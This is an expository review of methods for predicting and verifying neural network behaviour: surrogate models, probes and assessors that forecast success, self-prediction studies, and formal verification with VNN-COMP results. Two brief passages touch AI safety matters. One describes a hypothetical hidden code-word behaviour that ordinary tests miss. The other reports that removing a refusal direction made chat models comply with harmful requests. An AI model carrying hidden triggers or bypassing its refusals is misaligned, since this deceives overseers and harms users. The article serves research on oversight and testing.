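
A surrogate can also be the original network with some of its computation skipped. Early exit stops at an intermediate layer and converts that layer's activations into token probabilities, a step that normally follows the last layer. This works if the later layers only refine a prediction that the earlier layers have already formed.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested how many layers a model could skip by stopping early. Their rule stops once a layer's output is similar enough to the final output, which a real system would not yet have. With the threshold set to keep the loss of accuracy within five percentage points, the best result was 7.3 per cent of layers skipped, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a multiple-choice test. On the same test, Llama 2 skipped 4.7 per cent, Llama 3 skipped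 0.2 per cent and Qwen2 skipped none. In newer models, the intermediate outputs tend to resemble the final one only near the last layer.

A rule that stops as soon as the top token is correct might skip more layers, so this isn't a strict upper limit. Larger models also looked more suitable on the researchers' similarity score. Extra training can make early exit work better, but it changes the model the surrogate was meant to predict.

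Another approach skips individual neurons. For each token, many neurons have activations near zero, so leaving them out changes the layer's output little. Identifying these neurons without much computation is difficult. According to Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, computing the activations takes over two-thirds of the work in the kind of layer that most language models use. Practical methods therefore rely on rougher signals or train a small predictor to choose the neurons. Larger models generally tolerate more skipping, but how much varies by task, so a cut-off tuned on one dataset may not suit another. Szatkowski and colleagues put the resulting speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

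Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, studied models that already run only a few of their experts for each token. When they switched off 89 per cent of the neurons in the active experts of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, it kept 95 per cent of its average score on mostly multiple-choice tests. Switching off neurons did more harm to written reasoning. When they switched off 95 per cent of the neurons in the experts that a 35-billion-weight model selects separately for each token, its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 61.5 to 59.8, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 90.6 to 76.0.

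On GSM8K, the 5 per cent of tokens that diverged most from the full model accounted for 55 per cent of the total divergence. A small trained predictor that kept more neurons on for sensitive tokens restored the score to 89.8, with about 93 per cent of the neurons still off. The predictor's training data included GSM8K problems, but it also restored most of the lost score on a reasoning test that was not in that data.

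These tests mainly measure accuracy, so here too they can miss cases where the two models answer differently. With only 10 per cent of its neurons switched off, the 35-billion-weight model scored 63.7 on the science test, 2.2 points more than the full model, so it must have answered at least 2.2 per cent of the questions differently.

How a model is run can matter as much as the task. Software often processes several prompts together and has to skip the same neurons for all of them. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) found that TEAL, a method that sets its cut-offs from single prompts, lost 58 to 68 percentage points of accuracy when prompts were processed together and the target was to skip 50 per cent of neurons. Choosing which neurons to skip just once, before the answer begins, failed on long reasoning even for a single prompt, because different neurons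 become important as the text develops.

### Replacing a network with a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, replace a network that has one hidden layer with a linear or quadratic formula. A linear formula adds a constant to a multiple of each input number, and a quadratic one also includes products of two input numbers. Belrose and Rigg choose the coefficients that minimise the mean squared error over Gaussian inputs, and derive formulas that give these coefficients directly from the weights. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and fit a curve to the results.

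The linear fit depends on the network's mean output and on the covariance between its output and each input. If the inputs are Gaussian, the sum y that enters a hidden neuron is Gaussian too, with a mean m and standard deviation s that follow from the weights. The averages for a ReLU neuron are then

mean of ReLU(y) = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

covariance of ReLU(y) with xⱼ = (covariance of y with xⱼ) × Φ(m/s)

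where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left, so Φ(m/s) is the probability that the neuron is active. Weighting these results by the output weights and adding them up gives the averages for the whole network. The quadratic fit also needs averages of ReLU(y) multiplied by two inputs, which Belrose and Rigg reduce to integrals over a single variable.

For one neuron with m = 0 and s = 1, the best line is about 0.40 + 0.50y, which explains 73 per cent of the variance in the neuron's output. The best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y², which explains 97 per cent. But approximations that fit each neuron well may still fit the network poorly. In the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the slopes of the two neurons cancel, so if the difference between the inputs is a standard Gaussian, the best line explains none of the variance in the network's output. The best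 quadratic explains 88 per cent.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The quadratics explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the networks' outputs on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitated the ten digits. An exact quadratic fit for that mixture required too much computation, because 784 pixels give 307,720 squares and products, so they calculated coefficients for simpler Gaussian inputs and improved them by training on samples.

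The full quadratic doesn't necessarily save computation either. For ten outputs, it needs about 3.1 million quadratic coefficients, which is more than the number of weights in the original network unless that network has at least about 3,900 hidden neurons. The quadratic's purpose was to make the network easier to analyse, as with the replacement models that interpretability researchers build for language models.

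The linear formula did capture features that the network uses. Each image has 784 dimensions, but when Belrose and Rigg removed just the four patterns that mattered most to the formula, the network's accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Removing ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

A surrogate that explains all but a few per cent of the variance can still miss the behaviour that matters. Suppose a network's output jumps by five standard deviations on one input in a thousand. The jump adds only about 2.5 per cent to the variance, so a surrogate that misses it can still explain about 97.5 per cent. Errors can also grow quickly as inputs move away from those used for the fit. At y = −10, the quadratic for the single neuron gives about 15, while the ReLU gives 0.

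### Agreement on familiar inputs

If a surrogate agrees with the original on all of 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.1 per cent of inputs from the same distribution. This result places no limit on how often they disagree on inputs from another distribution.

A small model's agreement with the original can fall quickly when the inputs change. Abramovich and colleagues trained draft models for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on texts of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. The drafts became much less accurate once the input exceeded the training length, though a standard adjustment to how the models represent position restored much of the lost accuracy. Another draft model's reduced vocabulary lacked about 22 per cent of the tokens the large model used on multilingual requests. In speculative decoding these failures only slow generation,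 because the large model checks every draft. If the small model answered alone, its errors would appear in the output.

Ordinary tests can miss a hidden behaviour that a student model, trained to imitate the original, has failed to copy. Suppose the original behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular code word. If the student is trained only on ordinary prompts, its training data contains no examples of the other behaviour, so it is unlikely to learn it. The two models can then agree on every ordinary test, and someone would have to run the original on a prompt containing the code word to find the difference.

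## Can a language model's behaviour on a given prompt be forecast before it answers?

People often need to know much less about a model's answer than the whole output, which a surrogate has to reproduce. They may only need to know whether the answer will be correct, whether the model will refuse, how long the response will be or which of four options it will choose. A forecast of one such feature can use the prompt alone, the activations the model computes while reading the prompt, or the model's own answer when asked what it would do.

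Most research so far has tried to forecast whether a model's answer will be correct. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, a forecaster that always predicts "correct" is right 90 per cent of the time but never identifies a failure. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the forecaster gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Giving every prompt the same score yields 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1.

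### The limit set by random decoding

Language models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model answers a question correctly on 70 per cent of runs, the best forecast for any single run is that it will answer correctly, and that forecast will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Knowing the weights better can't reduce this error unless the forecaster also knows the random numbers used to draw the tokens.

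The AUROC has a ceiling for the same reason. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of success on half of its prompts and a 20 per cent chance on the other half. A forecaster that gives each prompt its exact chance of success ranks 64 per cent of the success–failure pairs correctly, ties on 32 per cent and reverses 4 per cent. If ties count as half, its AUROC is only 0.80.

The ceiling disappears if the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Taking a majority vote over several answers also reduces the randomness. With two possible answers and a 70 per cent chance of success on each run, a vote over five runs is correct 84 per cent of the time. One can also forecast the success rate instead of the outcome of one run.

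### Assessors that see only the prompt

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a language model will answer a prompt correctly, without running the language model on that prompt. It learns from a record of earlier prompts and whether the language model answered each one correctly. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with 12 assessors each. Each assessor converts the text of a question into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier turns that list into a probability of success. The assessors learned from results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and then made forecasts for new questions.

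PredictaBoard's main measure starts from the share of errors a user will tolerate. The user accepts only the questions whose forecast is above some threshold and rejects the rest. The "predictably valid region" is the largest share of questions the user can accept while the model's error rate on them stays within the tolerance. If the model's overall accuracy is A and the tolerance is t, a perfect assessor could accept every question the model gets right, plus enough wrong ones to use up the tolerance:

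largest possible region = A/(1 − t)

The best model in the collection answered about 75 per cent of questions correctly. For such a model, a perfect assessor could accept 94 per cent of questions at an error tolerance of 20 per cent, 83 per cent at 10 per cent and 79 per cent at 5 per cent. A useless assessor could accept no questions at any of these tolerances, because about 25 per cent of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

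The best real pairs did well at a tolerance of 20 per cent, but their regions shrank drastically at 10 and 5 per cent and nearly vanished at stricter levels. A perfect assessor would still have accepted about three-quarters of the questions at those stricter levels, so the regions shrank mainly because the forecasts were weak. Most assessors were only slightly better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The best scored about 0.15 on another measure, where always forecasting the model's average scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1.

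Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the assessor's worst forecasts for a version of GPT-4o. When the assessor rated success as likely but GPT-4o failed, the question was usually short and looked straightforward. The successes it had rated least likely were mostly on very long questions, many about law or engineering. The assessor seems to have relied on how hard a question looks. People may not do much better, since an earlier test found that they were only slightly better than chance at forecasting GPT-4's performance.

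More informative descriptions of the prompt can improve the forecast. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question requires. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. An assessor using only these 19 numbers reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across 15 language models.

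That is well above PredictaBoard's 0.7, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so an assessor can score well partly by recognising which benchmark a question belongs to. An assessor that used only averaged word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the question's words, reached 0.81 on the same collection. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from training, its score fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to forecast success from the text, fell from 0.84 to 0.69. The assessor using the ratings fell only to 0.75, so it had learned something more general. Its score dropped most when it forecast reasoning models, from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

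Training this assessor takes about four seconds on a laptop, but the preparation takes far more computation. The language model under study must first answer thousands of questions, and another language model must make 18 ratings of every new question. Those ratings may well take more computation than answering the question, so the method is useful for avoiding serious mistakes but not necessarily for saving computation.

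### Reading the activations before the first token

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. To forecast an answer, researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model produces its first token. This still requires a partial run, because the model has to process the whole prompt through some or all of its layers, but it doesn't have to generate the answer.

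The longer the answer, the more computation this saves. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the probe reads a layer halfway through the network. The partial run takes about 0.5 per cent of the computation of a full run if the answer would be 10,000 tokens long, and nearly half if it would be five tokens long.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of linear probe. They ran six open models on thousands of trivia questions with greedy decoding and recorded the activations h at the last token of each question. They then averaged the activations separately over the questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

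score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. As few as 160 questions were enough for a fairly reliable direction.

The table gives the AUROC of three predictors for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights: this probe, an assessor that used only the question's text, and the model's own stated confidence. The probe and the assessor learned only from the trivia questions.

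| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For the other five models, the assessor beat the probe on familiar trivia questions. The probe, which uses the activations, almost always did better on new kinds of factual question. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also had very low scores, which suggests that the direction reflects something like confidence. But no method did much better than chance on GSM8K for any of the models.

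Despite that failure, activations can still contain information about success in mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics problems. For a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, their probe reached 0.84 with greedy decoding, while a baseline using only the words in the question reached 0.64. The gain was smaller on programming problems, where the probes for two Qwen coding models reached 0.90 and 0.91 and the word baseline reached 0.84 and 0.86. For a general-purpose Qwen model with greedy decoding, the length of the question predicted success in mathematics better than the linear probe did, at 0.73 against 0.68.

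Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy answers are generally easier to forecast than majority votes over five randomly sampled ones, because greedy answers contain less noise. But among the three models they compared, the AUROC was higher for greedy answers in one, almost the same in another and much lower in the third. Voting also removes much of the randomness, so the difference may depend more on which questions each method gets right.

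Forecasts got worse when a model reasoned for longer. As OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because these figures average three sets of problems, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model missed just two of those at high effort. On a larger set of competition problems, the rank correlation between the forecast and the actual success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. Probes were much more accurate at predicting how hard students had found the same problems, with correlations of at least 0.83.

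Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose, for each problem, among five options that differed in model or reasoning effort. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort at about 70 per cent lower cost. Every model still has to process the prompt, but that takes little computation compared with generating a long chain of thought.

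A probe can also read the activations a little later, after the reasoning has begun. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The probe forecast which multiple-choice option the model would pick, using activations recorded before the answer appeared in the text. On 155 wrong answers, it predicted the correct option 70 per cent of the time and the option the model actually picked only 17 per cent of the time. When two runs on the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each run to its own option 54 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. It had apparently learned which answer the question usually leads to, and couldn't predict the outcome of a particular run.

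Refusal may be easier to read from activations than correctness. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction, again a difference between two averages, controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But they tested what causes refusals, so their results don't establish how accurately the direction forecasts refusals on borderline prompts.

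### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 programming tasks before the models attempted them. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task while working out its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

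Models don't reliably get better at predicting their own success as they work on a task. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models repeatedly estimate their chances of success while fixing faults in real software. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were also comparatively unreliable when they rated their skill at a whole task from its description.

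Training can improve self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of a hypothetical response, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on equivalent data about that model to compare how well each predicted it. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Training on more examples did not close the gap.

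Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has access to information about itself that its past behaviour doesn't reveal. In a further test, they trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

The advantage had limits. Without the special training, the models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Even with it, they failed to beat that baseline at predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They could predict whether they would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", but another model could predict this just as well. Llama scored 74.5 per cent on its own behaviour and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent on Llama's,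 against a baseline of 50 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its response internally and then compute the requested property. If so, self-prediction doesn't save computation. Predicting the second character of a one-word response takes more computation than producing the word, because the prompt is longer. A forecast could save substantial computation when the response is long, but the model can't work out a long response in a single pass, which would explain why self-prediction fails in those cases.

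Later work has questioned whether a model has any special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities, but they tracked those of a near-identical model just as well, such as one trained the same way from different random weights. Song and colleagues argue that Binder's result could reflect differences between the models, since GPT-4o and Llama are not close relatives. But they gave their models no special training, so their experiment doesn't directly contradict Binder's.

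Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show why a baseline that sees only the prompt is essential. In earlier experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat them. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's design tests for special access, but note that simulating a forward pass would be enough to produce the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that although models predict themselves better than they predict other models, this needn't involve any awareness of their own processing.

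*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) repeated Binder's training method on newer models from four families. The models got better at predicting their response to a particular prompt, but no better at describing how they tend to behave across situations. A good score on single prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably describe its general behaviour.

### Single answers and averages

An average is much easier to forecast than a single answer, because independent errors largely cancel. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of success on each of 10,000 questions. The forecast "80 per cent correct" will be within one percentage point of the result about 99 times in 100. If we forecast "correct" for every question, we will be wrong about 2,000 times.

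Developers can forecast some averages even before they train a model. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described scaling laws for the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. With enough data and a suitable model size, the loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

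None of this identifies the questions a model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. Using that figure as the forecast for every problem gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, even if some of the problems are obviously easier than others. The figure also poorly predicts the model's average on other mathematics tests.

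An assessor can adjust its forecast of a model's average success rate to the difficulty of new questions. On familiar benchmarks, the probabilities from Zhou and colleagues' assessor differed from the observed success rates by about one percentage point on average, so adding up the probabilities should give a good estimate of how many questions in a batch the model will answer correctly. On new benchmarks, the gap grew to about four points. An error of that size may be small enough for choosing between models, but it is far too large for predicting failures that occur once in a million prompts.

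## Can one calculation cover every input in a region?

Even a very accurate forecast of an average doesn't rule out failures on particular inputs. Formal verification aims to do so by proving that the output has a required property for every input in a given set. The set and the property together are called a specification.

The first section described a network that computes |x₁ − x₂|. A specification for it could be that the output is at most 1.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A short calculation with ranges can prove this, but no number of test runs could.

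### Passing a region through the network

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the forward pass with a lower and an upper bound. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. The true range is 0 to 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it computes each neuron's range separately.

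Straight lines preserve it. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. The second neuron receives −z, so

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The two z terms cancel. Neither neuron's output can be negative, so the calculation recovers the exact range, 0 to 1, and proves the property.

Both methods extend to networks of any depth. Interval bound propagation calculates a neuron's lowest possible sum from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. It uses the opposite limits for the highest possible sum. This takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, but the ranges can widen quickly. In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, scaled so that typical activations stay the same size, each layer widens the ranges about ninefold, so seven layers widen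 them by a factor of nearly five million.

Linear bound propagation is tighter. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, and l is negative while u is positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Such a neuron is called unstable, since it is active for some inputs and inactive for others. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because its output is always z or always 0.

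CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use these lines to work backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, they write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, then replace each activation with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. That gives a formula in terms of the layer before, and they repeat the step until only the inputs remain. The maximum of the final formula is easy to find by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative.

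The method needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it has to start the substitution again from each layer. For a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, this takes roughly as much arithmetic as 2,000 forward passes. Memory is often the tighter limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the standard software keeps all the weights and line coefficients on one processor, and they adapt techniques from the training of large models to spread them over several.

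Some verifiers use other shapes. A zonotope describes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so it also keeps track of terms that cancel. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the common principle, which is to replace each of the network's operations with one that acts on sets and whose result contains every true output. Zonotopes lose no precision at the weights, but they do at the ReLUs. Bound propagation therefore still goes through every layer of the network, but it does so with sets instead of points, which avoids running the network on each input.

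### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds can be loose even for a very small network. Suppose four hidden neurons compute |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ + x₂ − 1|, again for inputs between 0 and 1. This sum equals twice the larger of the two inputs' distances from ½, so it never exceeds 1. But the upper lines bound each absolute value by 1, which bounds the output only by 2.

Better lines don't help, because even the tightest convex region around a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and the neuron's input z and above by the line joining the endpoints of the ReLU's graph. When both network inputs are ½, all four neurons receive 0 and output 0, but each triangle allows an output of up to ½, so the four outputs could sum to as much as 2.

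Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters in practice. For image classifiers, an attack can find a small change that alters the label, while a verifier can prove that still smaller changes do not. This leaves a gap between the two sizes, where nobody knows whether a change can alter the label. They used more than 22 years of processor time to find the exact optimum that these relaxations allow. Solving the relaxations exactly did not narrow the gap significantly, so the weakness came from the relaxation itself and not from fast methods' failure to solve it exactly.

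The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately as a function of its incoming sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of each neuron, and its fast algorithm outperforms the best possible method of this kind. Other verifiers add inequalities that link several neurons, or split the problem into cases.

### Splitting into cases

In the four-neuron network, two splits are enough to complete the proof. Splitting on the signs of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives four cases. In each case, every neuron is stable and the output is 2x₁ − 1, 1 − 2x₁, 2x₂ − 1 or 1 − 2x₂, none of which can exceed 1.

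Branch and bound automates this. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If that bound is inconclusive, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into a case where the neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative, and bounds each case. It drops any case it has proved and keeps splitting the others. For networks with only a few inputs, cutting the input region into smaller boxes may work better. Verifiers usually also run an attack to search for a counterexample.

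The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation. It adjusts the α in each lower line to tighten the bound, and uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to include the conditions from the splits in the same calculation. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 such neurons. Good bounds can let the verifier discard large groups of cases together, but this isn't guaranteed. Knowing how a network works can also shorten a proof, as the formula for the four-neuron network does.

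### Merging neurons

A verifier can also replace the network with a smaller one whose output is never below the original's. Any upper limit on the smaller network's output also holds for the original. Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz developed this approach in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019).

In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, both hidden neurons push the output up. They can be merged into one neuron that has the larger of their two weights from each input and the sum of their outgoing weights. Both larger weights are 1, so the merged network computes 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, this is never less than |x₁ − x₂| and its maximum is 4, which proves that the original network's output stays below 5.

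The merged network can't prove the limit of 1.5 because it outputs 4 at (1, 1). The original outputs 0 there, so this is a false alarm. The verifier then refines the small network by splitting a merged neuron and tries again. In a larger example in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original outputs −6 on one input and the merged network outputs 6. Splitting one merged neuron lowers the merged network's output to 1. In the worst case, refinement restores the whole original network, and the work done on the smaller networks is wasted.

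*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar ranges over the region being studied, then uses the smaller network to produce a proof that another program can check. Unlike the distilled models described earlier, which can be wrong in either direction, the merged network can only overestimate the original's output, so its answers are useful even when they are far from the original's.

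### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced *Reluplex*, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, and showed that the problem it solves is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode 3-SAT, the logic problem from the section on complexity. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", a neuron can compute

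ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Adding up these neurons gives 0 exactly when every clause is true. Inputs such as ½ would let the network cheat, so a second output computes the smaller of x and 1 − x for each variable and adds up the results. It is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

Both outputs can then be 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Verification is also in NP, because checking a counterexample takes one forward pass. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

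This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses this kind of encoding for 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 cases, although trying every setting of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps.

### What verifiers can do now

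VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, 13 verifiers took part in the main track, which had 3,373 cases. α,β-CROWN won, settling 94 per cent of the cases with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92 per cent. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of six other verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

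The overall figure gives a great deal of weight to one set of 1,080 small problems. Results for individual sets vary much more:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
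| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu networks, which take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend whether to turn. In early tests, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished, but verifiers can now check every property in under two minutes.

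A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of its cases. The size of the input region, the number of unstable neurons and the kind of arithmetic matter more. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound with lines than a ReLU. The choice of cases also matters. For the vision transformers, the organisers of the set removed images that a simple verifier could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample, so the 123 came from the harder images that remained.

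Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the better of two networks trained to resist changes of up to 8 shades in 255 classified 57.7 per cent of images correctly. The verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for only 34.6 per cent of images. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the same photographs correctly, but without any such proof. Even with this training, 5 per cent of 60,000 checks across the six networks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

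### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the software that produced it has a bug. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

These counts may miss some errors. Nobody knows the right answer to most cases in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, and the next best reported 123. Few cases in that set have known counterexamples, so there is little chance of catching a false proof. The competition therefore also includes problems with hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN made its only error and NeuralSAT made eight.

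Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact while real software rounds them at every step. The competition's rules now require a counterexample to satisfy the original limits exactly before it can overturn a proof, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. That would catch many bugs in verifiers, but the checker would also have to account for rounding for the proof to apply to the deployed network.

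### Language models

GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights in its smallest version, is among the largest transformers on which researchers have tried this kind of input-to-output check. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when every number that represents the prompt changes slightly. They approximate the layers with a linear formula at the original prompt and add a term for the error.

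A guaranteed limit on that error is very loose. On a small test transformer, it was at least 75 times the error estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the sampled estimate, multiplied by a safety factor of two for GPT-2. They found no counterexamples in their tests, but an estimate from samples could miss an unusual input, so the result for the whole model is not a proof. Their strict guarantees cover narrower properties, such as which token an attention head in the first layer weights most heavily.

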